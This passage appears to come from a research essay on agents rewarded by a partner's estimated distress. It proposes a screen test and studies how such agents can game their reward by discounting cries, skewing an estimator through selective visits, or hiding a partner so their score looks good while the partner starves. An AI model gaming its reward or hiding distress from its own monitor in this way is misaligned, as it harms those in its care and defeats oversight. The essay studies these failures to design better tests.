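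If partners at High cried all the time, the cry would carry no information, and a truly hungry partner could not get fed sooner by crying. If partners can learn when to cry, the module has to keep learning how much weight to give their cries. Discounting a cry also lowers the estimated distress, so if the agent's reward influences what the module learns, the module could learn to discount sincere cries.

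### Estimators that drift

Mohamed and colleagues removed that pressure by keeping the social term out of the estimator's training, but an agent can still distort an estimator's output by choosing what to look at.

Suppose half of all patients are in distress, but a robot checks only quiet rooms, where a tenth of patients are. An estimator that learns from these visits will estimate the overall rate of distress at 10%. With the earlier values of 0.5 for the coupling weight and 1 for the drive of a patient in distress, the penalty for an unseen patient falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The robot then has even less reason to enter a noisy room, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

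The designer can break this loop by scheduling some visits at random and using only those visits to set the general rate. This works only if the robot can't skip the random visits. They also take time and disturb some patients without benefiting them.

### A screen for the food-sharing partner

None of the agents built by Yoshida and Man, by Sanyal, or by Mohamed and colleagues had an action that hides a partner. The food-sharing world would need only a few changes to test such an action.

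At each step, the agent would choose EAT or PASS as before, and would also raise or lower a screen. While the screen is up, the partner's display reaches neither the policy nor the reward module. Moving the screen should not use up the agent's turn, because if looking took a turn, the agent would do better to pass food, which also takes a turn and makes the partner High for certain.

The partner's starvation should no longer end the episode, because otherwise its true state would affect the agent's return even when the screen hides the partner. Each episode could instead run for a fixed 2,000 steps while the experimenter records the partner's real energy level. In a control condition, the screen would move but hide nothing.

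The predictions below follow from the transition probabilities and assume that the agent behaves optimally in the long run and that w = 0.5. The module has information about every PASS except where its score is memoryless.

| What the reward module uses | Predicted use of the screen | Partner at Low |
|---|---|---|
| True state, or a sensor behind the screen | Stays down | 9% of steps |
| Current display, with High as the default | Stays up, and the agent always eats | Nearly always |
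| Likeliest state | Stays up, and the agent passes every seventh step | 25% |
| Expected drive, with a belief that worsens at the true rate | Stays down | 9% |
| Current display, High as the default, and a bonus for looking | Stays down if the bonus is worth more than about 0.16 of drive per step | 9% |

The agent scored on its partner's most likely state would feed the partner just before the module's guess changed to Low, so its own score would look excellent even though the partner went hungry a quarter of the time.

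An agent can keep the screen up without neglecting its partner, so the experimenter has to measure the partner's energy as well. An agent that kept the screen up and alternated EAT and PASS would leave its partner Low on only 5% of steps, fewer than with an agent that watches and waits for hunger. Under the expected drive, watching beats this routine by only about 0.06 in average drive, so some trained agents might well settle on it.

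Two of the designs need a different version of the test. Testing planning with a shared model requires an agent that plans, a cry that reaches the planner through the screen, and a penalty for each PASS. If the reward module doesn't receive the cry, the agent should sometimes hide a crying partner to put off a meal that incurs the penalty, because the module's estimate rises only gradually. If the planner and the module share one model, the agent should gain nothing by hiding the partner.

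For a reward that responds to believed distress, the most important factor is when the predictor learns. If it learns only while the screen is down, the agent should go on feeding a hidden partner. If it also learns while the screen is up, the agent should feed the partner at first and then gradually stop. Yoshida and Man's 25,000 training steps might be too few to see that happen.
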